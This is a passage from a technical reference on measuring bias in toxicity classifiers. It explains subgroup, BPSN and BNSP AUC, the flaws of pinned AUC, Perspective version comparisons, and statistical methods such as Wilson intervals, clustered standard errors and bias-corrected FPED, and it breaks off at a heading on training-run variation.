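AUC is the share of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless text in which the harmful text scores higher, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two kinds of text perfectly. AUC is also the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves.

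Computing AUC separately for each group doesn't reveal bias when a classifier scores every text about a group too high. Adding 0.3 to every score in a group leaves the order of its texts unchanged, so the group's AUC stays the same even if harmless texts now cross the threshold.

Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that scored comments containing "short", both toxic and harmless, much higher than comments containing "tall" or "average". AUC was 0.93 within each group but only 0.79 for all comments combined, because many harmless "short" comments outscored toxic comments from the other groups. The combined AUC shows that something is wrong, but not which group is affected.

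Researchers still report AUC by group. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), each of the eight language models had its highest hate-speech AUC on posts about either LGBTQ+ people or Christians, and its lowest on posts about either women or black people. The average gap between the best and worst groups was 0.12. Comparing AUCs helps identify groups for which a model has trouble telling hateful posts from non-hateful ones, but a model can have a high AUC on posts about LGBTQ+ people and still have a high FPR on them.

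### Pinned AUC and why it failed

Dixon and colleagues tried to solve the problem with "pinned AUC". For each term, they combined a sample of texts containing it with an equal-sized sample from the whole test set and computed AUC on the mixture. In the simulation, "short" scored 0.79 and the other two terms 0.84, so the measure identified the affected group. They also summed the differences between each term's pinned AUC and the overall AUC. In their experiment with balanced training data, this sum fell by 36%, from 6.37 to 4.07.

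The following year, the team reported a flaw in pinned AUC in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019). The measure can hide bias unless the tester carefully controls the shares of harmful and harmless texts in the test set. For example, removing harmless texts about one group can raise that group's pinned AUC even though the model has not changed.

Splitting pinned AUC into four parts shows why. Each pair contains one harmful text and one harmless text, and each text comes from either the subgroup sample or the general sample. Pinned AUC is the average of the AUCs for the four combinations, weighted by each combination's share of the pairs. If *p* is the harmful share of the subgroup sample and *q* is the harmful share of the general sample, the weights are proportional to the products below.

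| Harmful text from | Harmless text from | Weight proportional to | Weight when *p* = *q* = 1/2 | Weight after removing half the harmless subgroup texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | Subgroup | *p*(1 − *p*) | 25% | 23% |
| General sample | Subgroup | *q*(1 − *p*) | 25% | 17% |
| Subgroup | General sample | *p*(1 − *q*) | 25% | 34% |
| General sample | General sample | *q*(1 − *q*) | 25% | 26% |

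The second row detects false positives because it compares harmless subgroup texts with harmful texts in general. Removing half of the harmless subgroup texts raises *p* to two thirds and lowers that row's weight from 25% to 17%. If the AUC is 0.5 in that row and 0.99 in the other three, the removal raises pinned AUC from 0.87 to 0.91, so the same model looks less biased.

The problem is worse in real data. In Civil Comments, 28.4% of the comments that mention gay people are toxic, compared with 8% overall. At those rates, the weight of the second row falls to about 10%. Pinned AUC therefore gives the least weight to false positives for the groups that people attack most often, even though a classifier is most likely to flag harmless comments that mention those groups.

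Hartmann and colleagues still used pinned AUC in their 2025 study, but first balanced every group's texts so that half were hateful. Balancing keeps the four weights equal but does not separate false positives from false negatives, so Amazon's lower pinned AUC for LGBTQIA+ people on Civil Comments (85%, against 95% for women) could reflect either.

### Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC

Borkan and colleagues stopped averaging the parts and reported them separately. They call harmful texts "positive" and harmless ones "negative", which explains the names of their three AUCs:

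- Subgroup AUC compares harmful and harmless texts within the subgroup.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmful background texts with harmless subgroup texts. A low value points to false positives in the subgroup.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmful subgroup texts with harmless background texts. A low value points to false negatives in the subgroup.

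They added two average equality gaps (AEGs), which compare texts with the same label. The negative AEG is the probability that a random harmless subgroup text scores higher than a random harmless background text, minus 0.5. The positive AEG does the same for harmful texts. Both run from −0.5 to 0.5, and values above zero mean that subgroup texts tend to score higher.

Here is an example with 16 invented scores:

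| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90 |
| Subgroup | 0.35, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.92, 0.95 |

Each comparison has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs:

Subgroup AUC = 16/16 = 1.00

BPSN AUC = 12/16 = 0.75

BNSP AUC = 16/16 = 1.00

Negative AEG = 15/16 − 0.5 = +0.44

Positive AEG = 14/16 − 0.5 = +0.38

The four wrongly ordered BPSN pairs involve two harmful background texts. The one at 0.50 scores below three harmless subgroup texts, and the one at 0.65 scores below the harmless subgroup text at 0.70, so no single threshold works for both groups. A threshold of 0.45 perfectly separates harmful from harmless background texts but flags three of the four harmless subgroup texts. Raising it to 0.70 clears those three but misses half of the harmful background texts.

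A low BPSN AUC, a high BNSP AUC and a negative-AEG above zero together indicate false positives, and they can occur even when subgroup AUC is perfect. A low BPSN AUC could also arise because harmful background texts score too low, so the tester should check the background's own AUC and compare BPSN AUC across groups. If only one group's value is low, the classifier is scoring that group's harmless texts too high.

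Borkan and colleagues simulated several kinds of bias to find out which measures respond to each:

| Subgroup scores, compared with background | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Negative AEG | Positive AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| Much higher | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Much lower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
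| Harmful and harmless texts closer together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | +0.48 | −0.48 |
| More spread out, without overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

When the researchers made most of the subgroup's texts harmful and kept the same large upward shift, BPSN AUC stayed at 0.76. Unlike pinned AUC, it compares only harmless texts from the subgroup with harmful texts from the background, so the ratio of harmful to harmless texts does not affect it.

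In the first row, the AEGs show a shift that barely changes the AUCs. Whether the shift matters depends on the threshold, since one placed between the harmless and harmful texts would still separate them almost perfectly. In the last row, none of the five measures shows a difference, even though some harmless subgroup texts score higher than any harmless background text and a low enough threshold would flag them.

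BPSN and BNSP AUC both compare texts across groups. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) proposed measuring the difference between two such cross-group AUCs, which is 0.25 (1.00 − 0.75) in the example above. They applied this measure to predictions of reoffending, income and cardiac arrest, and found disparities that were not apparent from AUCs within each group.

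Researchers still use the three AUCs for language models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) computes each one for every identity and combines the values with a generalised mean. This means raising each value to a power, averaging the results and taking the corresponding root. A negative power gives low values more weight. For three groups with BPSN AUCs of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.57, the ordinary mean is 0.85, while a power of −5 gives 0.69. Like FPED, the combined score does not identify the affected group.

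### Two versions of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues used their measures to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, whose developers had added harmless training text containing over-flagged terms. The results are now history, but they show how the measures behave on a real classifier. On the templated sentences:

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative AEG, version 1 | Negative AEG, version 6 |
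|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | +0.47 | +0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | +0.41 | +0.32 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | +0.26 | +0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

The 0.43 for "homosexual" means that a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more than half the time. Subgroup AUC for the same term was already 0.98, so someone who tested each group separately would have found almost nothing wrong.

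By version 6, most of the wrongly ordered pairs were gone, but the negative AEGs had barely changed. Borkan and colleagues conclude that the upward shift had shrunk without disappearing. The AEG is a poor measure of how much it shrank, because it measures how often subgroup texts score higher, not by how much. When nearly every harmless sentence containing "gay" scores higher than nearly every other harmless sentence, the AEG is close to its limit of 0.5, whether the typical difference in score is 0.2 or 0.6.

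AUCs were lower on real comments than on the templates, indicating more bias. Bias toward high scores was strongest for comments about black people, gay people and Jews, and weakest for those about men, Christians and Asians. It was also stronger in comments of fewer than 100 characters. In version 1, the scores of harmless and toxic short comments about gay people overlapped almost completely.

Version 6 improved mostly on those short comments, and the two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths. This fits the developers' choice of extra training text, which was mostly short because the imbalance was greatest in short comments. The versions may also have differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than Dixon and colleagues' controlled experiment. But the developers had added no harmless text about some groups, such as black people and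 Asians, and results for those groups did not improve on short comments. This suggests that the added text caused the improvement for the others.

Researchers can repeat the test on the live Perspective API only until December 31, 2026, when the service closes, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Good overall figures and large gaps

A newer study, *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, shows how much a good overall AUC can conceal. In it, Surana trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments. The model had an overall AUC of 0.940 and misclassified 5.35% of the test comments. It was also well calibrated overall, meaning that its scores matched the actual share of toxic comments, so about 70% of the comments scoring about 0.7 were toxic. The average gap between the scores and the actual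 share was 0.013.

| Group mentioned | Test comments | BPSN AUC | Error rate minus background's, in points | Calibration mismatch minus background's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 276 | 0.780 | +19.9 | +0.077 |
| Black | 146 | 0.764 | +16.7 | +0.085 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.801 | +16.5 | +0.087 |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.850 | +11.6 | +0.134 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.823 | +9.3 | +0.061 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.912 | +3.8 | +0.032 |

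The overall figures look good because 91% of the test comments are in the background group. The error gaps combine false positives and false negatives, so they also depend on the share of a group's comments that are toxic. Surana's percentages imply that about 34% of the comments about white people were toxic. A classifier that missed half of the toxic comments and flagged 1% of the harmless ones in every group would have an error rate of 18% on comments about white people, but 5% on a group with 8% toxic comments. The low BPSN AUCs are better evidence of false positives, because the share of toxic comments does not affect them.

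The calibration gaps also need caution because they depend partly on group size. Surana sorted each group's scores into 15 bins and compared the average score in each bin with the share of toxic comments. The 83 comments about Jews average between five and six per bin, so even perfectly calibrated scores would produce a mismatch by chance. Chance has little effect on the much larger background group.

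Surana also trained a version that gave more weight to rare combinations of identity and label. BPSN AUC rose for every group, from 0.780 to 0.884 for white people and from 0.801 to 0.917 for gay men and lesbians. But at a threshold of 0.5, the error gap for white people grew from 19.9 to 21.7 points. The new model also scored 4.3% of harmless comments about gay men and lesbians above 0.99, while the original scored none that high. These were only four comments, but a site that automatically deleted everything above 0.99 would have deleted them, and the higher BPSN AUC does not show this.

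Separate thresholds for each group did little to help the original model. They reduced the error gap for white people by 0.2 points and increased the gap for Muslims by 1.9. A tester can always equalise FPRs with separate thresholds, but Surana was trying to equalise total error. That requires a threshold that separates a group's toxic comments from its harmless ones, and many of the harmless comments scored as high as toxic ones.

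Another remedy is abstention, in which the model classifies only the clear cases and leaves those with scores near 0.5 to a moderator. When the original model left out the least certain 30% of comments, its overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. The gaps for men and women almost vanished, but the gap for white people was still 11.4 points. The remaining mistakes had scores far from 0.5, so moderators who review only uncertain cases would not see them.

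### Equal AUCs and unequal decisions

A moderator who works through comments in order of score can use BPSN AUC directly. A value of 0.75 means a harmless comment about the group has a one in four chance of being ahead of a harmful background comment in the queue. A site that deletes comments scoring above 0.8 needs to know how many harmless comments about each group exceed that threshold, which AUC does not measure.

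*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) illustrates the difference with a bank that lends to applicants from two groups if they score above a threshold. In both groups, a creditworthy applicant has the same chance of outscoring someone who will not repay, so the relevant AUCs are equal. But at a threshold of 0.85, the bank rejects 30% of creditworthy applicants from one group and 60% from the other. These rejection rates are equal only at 0.72, where the bank would also approve about a quarter of those who will not repay.

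Equal AUCs mean only that two curves have the same area under them. If the curves are continuous, they must meet somewhere between their endpoints, but possibly at a threshold that nobody would use. Borkan and colleagues similarly proved that when their own measure, the AEG, is zero, error rates are equal at some threshold, but the AEG does not show which one.

An AEG can even be misleading about which group has more false positives on a particular site. In the example that opened this section, group A's harmless sentences score higher than group B's in 68 of 100 pairs, which gives a negative AEG of +0.18 for group A. But on a site with a threshold of 0.8, the only false positives are sentences about group B.

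Vogel and colleagues found a milder version of this in criminal-justice data. They trained a model to predict reoffending and required equal BPSN AUCs for African-American defendants and others. The AUCs came out equal, but in the top quarter of scores, where a court would be likely to set its threshold, the model still made slightly more mistakes about African Americans who did not reoffend than about others who did not. The difference became very small when they instead required the groups' score distributions to match at chosen points within that range.

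A tester can check a range of thresholds in the same way without retraining anything. If a site might use any threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, the tester computes each group's FPR at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Because an FPR can only fall or stay the same as the threshold rises, a group's FPR at any threshold between two tested ones must lie within the range set by the two computed values. If two groups both have an FPR of 6% at 0.7 and 4% at 0.8, the gap between them cannot exceed two points at any threshold from 0.7 to 0.8.

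## How certain a difference between subgroups is

A false-positive rate (FPR) from a test set is an estimate, and another sample of similar texts would give a slightly different one. Only a subgroup's harmless texts count towards its FPR, so even a large test set can leave the rate for one group uncertain. Civil Comments has 1.8 million comments, but only about 1,000 are harmless and mention heterosexual people.

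If a classifier flags a share *p* of *n* independent harmless texts, the standard error is the typical distance between *p* and the rate a tester would find with unlimited texts of the same kind:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *p*. If the tester drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The table assumes that a classifier flags 10% of the harmless comments about each of three groups in Civil Comments.

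| Group mentioned | Harmless comments | Standard error, in points | 95% margin, in points | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual | 1,000 | 0.95 | ±1.9 | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| Transgender | 2,000 | 0.67 | ±1.3 | 8.8% to 11.4% |
| Male | 38,000 | 0.15 | ±0.3 | 9.7% to 10.3% |

The last column uses a formula that also works for small samples. With *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

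half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

With 1,000 texts, the two methods nearly agree. But if a classifier flags two of only 20 texts, the usual interval runs from −3% to 23%, and the Wilson interval from 3% to 30%. If it flags none, the usual interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that 20 texts are enough to be certain the classifier never makes a mistake.

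Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the usual interval for tests of language models, many of which have thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that it is too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals came close to 95%. Bootstrap intervals, which are based on repeatedly resampling the test texts, were also too narrow. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached the same two conclusions from simulations with 15 to 100 items. Wilson intervals require nothing extra and work for tests of every size, so there is little reason to use anything else for a single group's FPR.

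A gap between two groups' false-positive rates needs its own interval, because the intervals for the two rates can overlap even when the interval for the gap excludes zero. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of 1,000 harmless texts about one group and 13% of 1,000 about another. The 95% Wilson intervals for these rates overlap (8.3% to 12.0% and 11.1% to 15.2%). The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two rates' squared standard errors, which is 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points, which excludes zero.

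For small groups, Bowyer and colleagues mention a method Newcombe proposed in 1998, which calculates an interval for the gap from the two groups' Wilson intervals. In the invented example near the start of this reference, the classifier flagged 12 of 40 harmless comments in the subgroup and 36 of 900 in the background. Newcombe's method gives an interval of 14 to 41 percentage points for the gap. The interval excludes zero, so 40 comments are enough to show that a gap exists, but it is too wide to show the gap's size precisely.

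### How many harmless texts a test needs

A tester can work out the necessary sample size before collecting anything. The calculation needs two guesses at the FPRs, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and a choice of power, which is the chance that the test will detect a gap of that size. For 80% power and a test at the 5% level, each group needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

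| FPRs to tell apart | Harmless texts per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 60 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 |

When the background is very large, its rate is known almost exactly, so the subgroup needs fewer texts. Distinguishing a rate of 15% from one of 10% then takes about 400 texts instead of 680. The tester has to label more than that because some texts will be harmful. In Civil Comments, 28.4% of comments about gay people are harmful, so the tester would have to label about 950 to get 680 harmless ones.

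Surana's test set had about 92 harmless comments about gay men and lesbians. By the formula, if the background FPR is 10%, the group's FPR must be at least 22% for a test of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Finding no significant difference in such a test would therefore be weak evidence that the classifier treats the group equally.

A classifier can produce no false positives in a test even if its true FPR is above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no flags in *n* independent harmless texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no flags among 100 such texts can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 texts with no flags.

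For very small groups, no result can establish a difference. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) call this a resolution limit in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. They calculated that if a system rejects 90% of a population, a group must have at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before anyone can conclude that the system disadvantages it. Similarly, if a classifier passes 90% of harmless texts, a tester needs about 35 harmless texts about a group, all of them passed, to conclude that the group's FPR is below 10%.

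Ferrara and colleagues object to the common practice of calling a system unfair whenever a gap exceeds a fixed limit, such as 10 points. They trained models on criminal-justice and income data, split the data at random 20 times, and compared this rule with a statistical test. For one small group, the gap exceeded the limit in about half of the splits, but the test consistently showed too little evidence of unfairness. For one large group, the gap was under the limit but clearly not due to chance.

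With 38,000 texts per group, a gap of half a point is statistically significant but may not matter to anyone. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) criticizes most methods for reporting an interval without helping anyone choose between fixing a model, monitoring it, collecting more data and doing nothing. A practical solution is to decide in advance what gap would matter, say five points, and compare the whole interval with it. An interval from 6 to 12 points then calls for action, one from 1 to 3 does not, and one from 1 to 12, which includes five, calls for more texts.

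These calculations treat the labels as correct. Some testers now have a language model decide which comments are harmless, and check it against a small sample of human labels. Arawjo found that even when the model agrees closely with people, statistical tests on its labels can indicate differences that do not exist. His remedy, prediction-powered inference, uses a random sample of human labels to estimate the model's average error and corrects the result for it. The resulting interval also includes the uncertainty in this correction.

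### Sentences from the same template

The formulas so far require independent texts, but a classifier tends to get sentences from the same template right or wrong together.

The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a template are. It is 0 if sentences from the same template are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the classifier always flags all of them or none. With *m* sentences per template, the effective number of independent sentences is:

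effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose a tester has 770 harmless sentences about a group, 77 from each of ten templates, and ρ is 0.3. The effective number of sentences is 770 / (1 + 76 × 0.3) = 770 / 23.8, or about 32. At an FPR of 10%, the margin is ±10 points instead of the ±2 points the simple formula gives.

Adding more names hardly helps, because the effective number of sentences from ten templates cannot exceed 10 / 0.3, or about 33. If the tester instead wrote 77 templates and filled each in ten ways, the resulting 770 sentences would be equivalent to about 208 independent ones.

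Nobody has to know ρ in advance, because the results reveal how much the templates differ. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The tester scores each sentence 1 if the classifier flags it and 0 if not, and subtracts the group's FPR from each score. These differences are then summed within each template, and the clustered standard error is:

SE = √(sum of the squared template totals) / *n*

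For example, suppose the classifier flags all 77 sentences from one template and none from the other nine, for an FPR of 10%. The flagged template's total is 77 × 0.9 = 69.3, and each of the others is 77 × (−0.1) = −7.7. The standard error is 9.5 points, the same as for ten independent sentences, while the simple formula gives 1.1 points.

The adjustment is often large. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three public tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. On MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages and so resembles a set of filled-in templates, it was 1.9 times as large. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it was 1.1 times as large.

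Clustered standard errors are unreliable with few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on them were still too narrow for small tests. Only a Bayesian model worked at every size. In that model, each cluster has its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate. Resampling whole templates instead of single sentences is another common remedy, but with ten templates it amounts to a bootstrap with ten items, and Arawjo's software does not report any statistics below 15 items. The solution is to write more templates.

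Real texts can be clustered too, for example when one person writes many of the comments about a group. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares error rates for two groups of diabetes patients. The groups had 43 and 31 hospital readmissions, from only 38 and 24 patients.

### Comparing groups within templates

Templates also help when comparing groups, because every group appears in the same ones. A template that the classifier tends to flag raises every group's FPR, and this shared effect cancels when the tester subtracts one group's rate from another's. The invented results below are for ten templates, each with ten sentences about gay people and ten about Canadians.

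| Template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, gay | 0% | 10% | 20% | 0% | 60% | 30% | 80% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| FPR, Canadian | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 10% | 70% | 0% | 20% | 30% | 18% |
| Gap, in points | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 12 |

If the tester treats the two rows of rates as separate samples, the gap of 12 points has a margin of ±24 points, because the rates vary so much between templates. The gap's direction is then unknown. The gaps in the last row vary much less. Their standard deviation is 7.9 points, so their mean has a standard error of 7.9 / √10 = 2.5 points. With ten values the multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96, so the margin is ±5.6 points. Using these gaps, the tester can estimate from the same 200 sentences that the gap is between 6 and 18 points.

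In a set like HateCheck, each template contributes one sentence per group, so the sentences about two groups can be compared in pairs. For such data, Arawjo recommends an interval by Bonett and Price. Like McNemar's test for the House tweets, it uses the pairs in which the classifier flags only one sentence. It adds one to the count of such pairs in each direction and two to the total number of pairs. Suppose that among 96 harmless pairs, a classifier flags only the sentence about gay people in 14 and only the sentence about women in 3. The estimated gap is (15 − 4) / 98, or 11 percentage points, with an interval from 3 to 20 points. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for paired data, but in Arawjo's simulations the Bonett–Price interval was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster to compute.

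### These templates and other wordings

How uncertain a result is also depends on what the tester wants to know. If a classifier always gives the same text the same score, its FPR on a fixed list of 770 sentences is exact, and the tester needs an interval only to generalise beyond that list. An interval that treats the templates as fixed is enough for generalising to other names and adjectives in the same templates. To generalise to other templates they might have written, the tester needs a clustered interval.

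Miller's framework assumes that the questions in a test are a random sample from an unlimited supply of possible questions. But people write templates rather than drawing them at random, and one person's templates tend to resemble each other. If every template is a short self-description, even a correct clustered confidence interval does not apply to long arguments, jokes or counter-speech. In the rewording study by Seshadri and colleagues, new phrasings lowered FPED by a quarter, which shows how much results can change outside the original set of templates. Two people who write their templates separately can at least check whether their results agree to within the margins of error.

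### Testing many terms at once

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a difference when none exists. If a classifier has the same false-positive rate for every identity term and for the background, comparing 50 terms with the background will therefore produce 2.5 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 92%. Comparing every pair of terms would take 1,225 tests and produce about 61 false alarms on average.

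The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 50 terms, each is tested at the 0.1% level, which raises the multiplier for the margin of error from 1.96 to 3.29. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, but real gaps are harder to detect. Distinguishing a false-positive rate of 10% from one of 15% takes almost 1,500 harmless texts per group instead of 680.

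Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when results are correlated, as they are when every term appears in the same templates. Arawjo recommends two less strict methods. Shaffer's procedure uses the logical links between pairwise comparisons: if "gay" and "deaf" have equal rates, and so do "deaf" and "Muslim", then "gay" and "Muslim" must too. The Romano–Wolf procedure resamples the data, keeping the correlations intact, to estimate how large the biggest of the 50 gaps tends to be by chance. It tests the largest observed gap against that estimate, then repeats the process with the remaining terms. Arawjo advises using this procedure only with at least 30 items. For auditing large numbers of subgroups, *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* points to a method by Cherian and Candès that also uses resampling and gives guarantees that hold for all the subgroups together.

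None of these corrections works if the tester tries 50 terms and reports only the three with the largest gaps. The correction has to count every test the tester ran, including those for other thresholds and measures. Correcting for more tests makes real gaps harder to detect, but a tester can mostly avoid this by naming a few terms of interest in advance, or by using one set of texts to find suspicious terms and a new set to test them.

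### Small groups and intersections

The problem of small samples is worst for intersections of groups, such as black women or gay Muslims. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical evaluation set of 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 are women and 620 are women over 80, but only six are Hispanic women over 80. Testers often drop such groups or merge them into "other", so nobody finds out how well the system works for them.

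Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, had the same problem with toxic comments. Most identities appeared in well under 1% of their data, so for most of their analysis they compared comments that mentioned any religion with comments that mentioned none. Combining religions gives stable estimates but can hide a high FPR for comments that mention Muslims if the FPR for comments that mention Christians is low. The groups also overlapped. In one test set, 40% of the comments that mentioned men also mentioned women, so a comparison of the two groups would count those comments in both.

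Partial pooling is a compromise between separate estimates and one estimate for everybody. It moves each group's rate towards the average, and moves it further when the group is small:

pooled rate = average + τ² / (τ² + SE²) × (group's rate − average)

The tester estimates τ, the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, from all the groups together. Suppose the average FPR is 10% and τ is 5 points. A classifier that flags 8 of 25 harmless texts about a group has a raw FPR of 32%. The standard error for 25 texts, calculated from the average rate, is 6 points, so the multiplier is 5² / (5² + 6²) = 0.41 and the pooled rate is 19%. For a group with 1,000 texts and the same raw rate, the pooled rate is 31%.

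Herlihy and colleagues tested this and two related methods on hospital records, comparing estimates from 5,000 admissions with the results for all 73,988. All three methods were much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Their own method, structured regression, predicts each group's rate from the characteristics that define the group. For example, its estimate for older Hispanic women starts from the data on older people, Hispanic people and women, and departs from that starting point only if the group's own results are strong enough. Structured regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

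The regression can also show whether an intersection of identities has an effect beyond the sum of the separate effects. If a classifier over-flags comments about black people by 5 points and comments about women by 3, adding the two predicts a gap of 8 points for comments about black women. A gap of 20 would suggest that the combination has an additional effect.

Pooling makes the worst-treated group harder to find, because it lowers the estimate most for a small group with an exceptionally high true FPR. The tester should publish the raw counts beside the pooled rates. Herlihy and colleagues also warn against reading wide, overlapping intervals as evidence of equal treatment. They detected no differences in false-negative rates between groups in their data, but concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether any existed.

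### Why summaries of gaps come out too high

Random error makes a single group's FPR too high about as often as too low. But Lum, Zhang and Bower show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that measures summarising the gaps between groups, such as the False Positive Equality Difference (FPED), are too high on average, even when the estimate of each group's rate is unbiased.

Suppose that a term's true FPR equals the overall rate, and that random error makes the measured rate two points too high in half of all samples and two points too low in the other half. The errors average zero, but FPED ignores signs and counts two points every time. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of an absolute value is at least the absolute value of the average. If *Y* is a term's measured rate, *Ȳ* is the average over terms, and *μ* and *μ̄* are the true values, then:

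E|*Y* − *Ȳ*| ≥ |E(*Y* − *Ȳ*)| = |*μ* − *μ̄*|

The excess can be large. If a classifier's true FPR is exactly 10% for all 50 terms, its true FPED is zero. The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard errors. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* counts 1,514 templated sentences with "gay", half of which (757) are harmless. With 757 independent sentences per term, the standard error is 1.09 percentage points and the expected FPED is 50 × 0.8 × 0.0109, or about 0.4. With 50 sentences per term, the expected FPED is about 1.7. The true difference between the highest and lowest rates is also zero, but the expected measured difference is about 5 points with 757 sentences per term and 19 points with 50.

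Random error of this size does not undermine Dixon and colleagues' result, since their baseline had an FPED of about 7.4 per model. But an FPED of 1.7 from a small test may be due entirely to random error. The bias also distorts comparisons, because a test with fewer sentences per term tends to give a higher FPED for the same classifier. In simulations that divided 5,000 people evenly among 5 to 150 groups, Lum and colleagues found that every summary measure they tried was too high, and that the error grew with the number of groups.

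They propose using the variance of the groups' rates instead, because its bias has a simple formula. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the squared standard errors. With *K* groups, the corrected estimate is therefore:

corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − (1/*K*) Σ SE²

A negative corrected variance counts as zero. In the earlier example, the four terms have FPRs of 30%, 18%, 10% and 2%. The variance is 142.7 squared points, so the standard deviation is 11.9 points. With 1,000 sentences per term, the mean squared standard error is 1.2 squared points, and the correction makes almost no difference. With 50 per term, the mean rises to 23.4, and subtracting it from the variance gives a corrected standard deviation of 10.9 points.

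An interval for the variance needs more care. The ordinary bootstrap draws new samples from the test texts, recomputes the variance each time and takes the middle 95% of the results. Lum and colleagues tried this on simulated data with 100 groups of about 50 people each. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true variance.

| Groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
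|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, same true rate | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Different sizes, same true rate | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Same size, different true rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different sizes, different true rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The bootstrap fails because it adds random error to rates that already contain some. The measured rate *Y* differs from the true rate *μ* by chance, and the resampled rate *Y*\* then differs from *Y* by chance. Adding the two sources gives:

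Var(*Y*\*) = 2*μ*(1 − *μ*)/*n* − *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*n*²

This is almost twice the original sampling variance, so subtracting the original variance once leaves the resampled estimates too high. The double correction subtracts the whole amount from each bootstrap result, using *Y*\* in place of the unknown *μ*. Lum and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts income. The uncorrected intervals indicated that true-positive rates differed by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

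The formula assumes independent texts, so for templates the tester would need clustered standard errors. A simpler check for FPED is to shuffle the results among the identity terms within each template, keeping all of one term's results together, and compute FPED again. Repeating this a thousand times shows what values would occur if the terms made no difference. If the real FPED is 1.7 and the shuffled values average 1.6, the test has found no evidence of bias.

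### Variation between training runs

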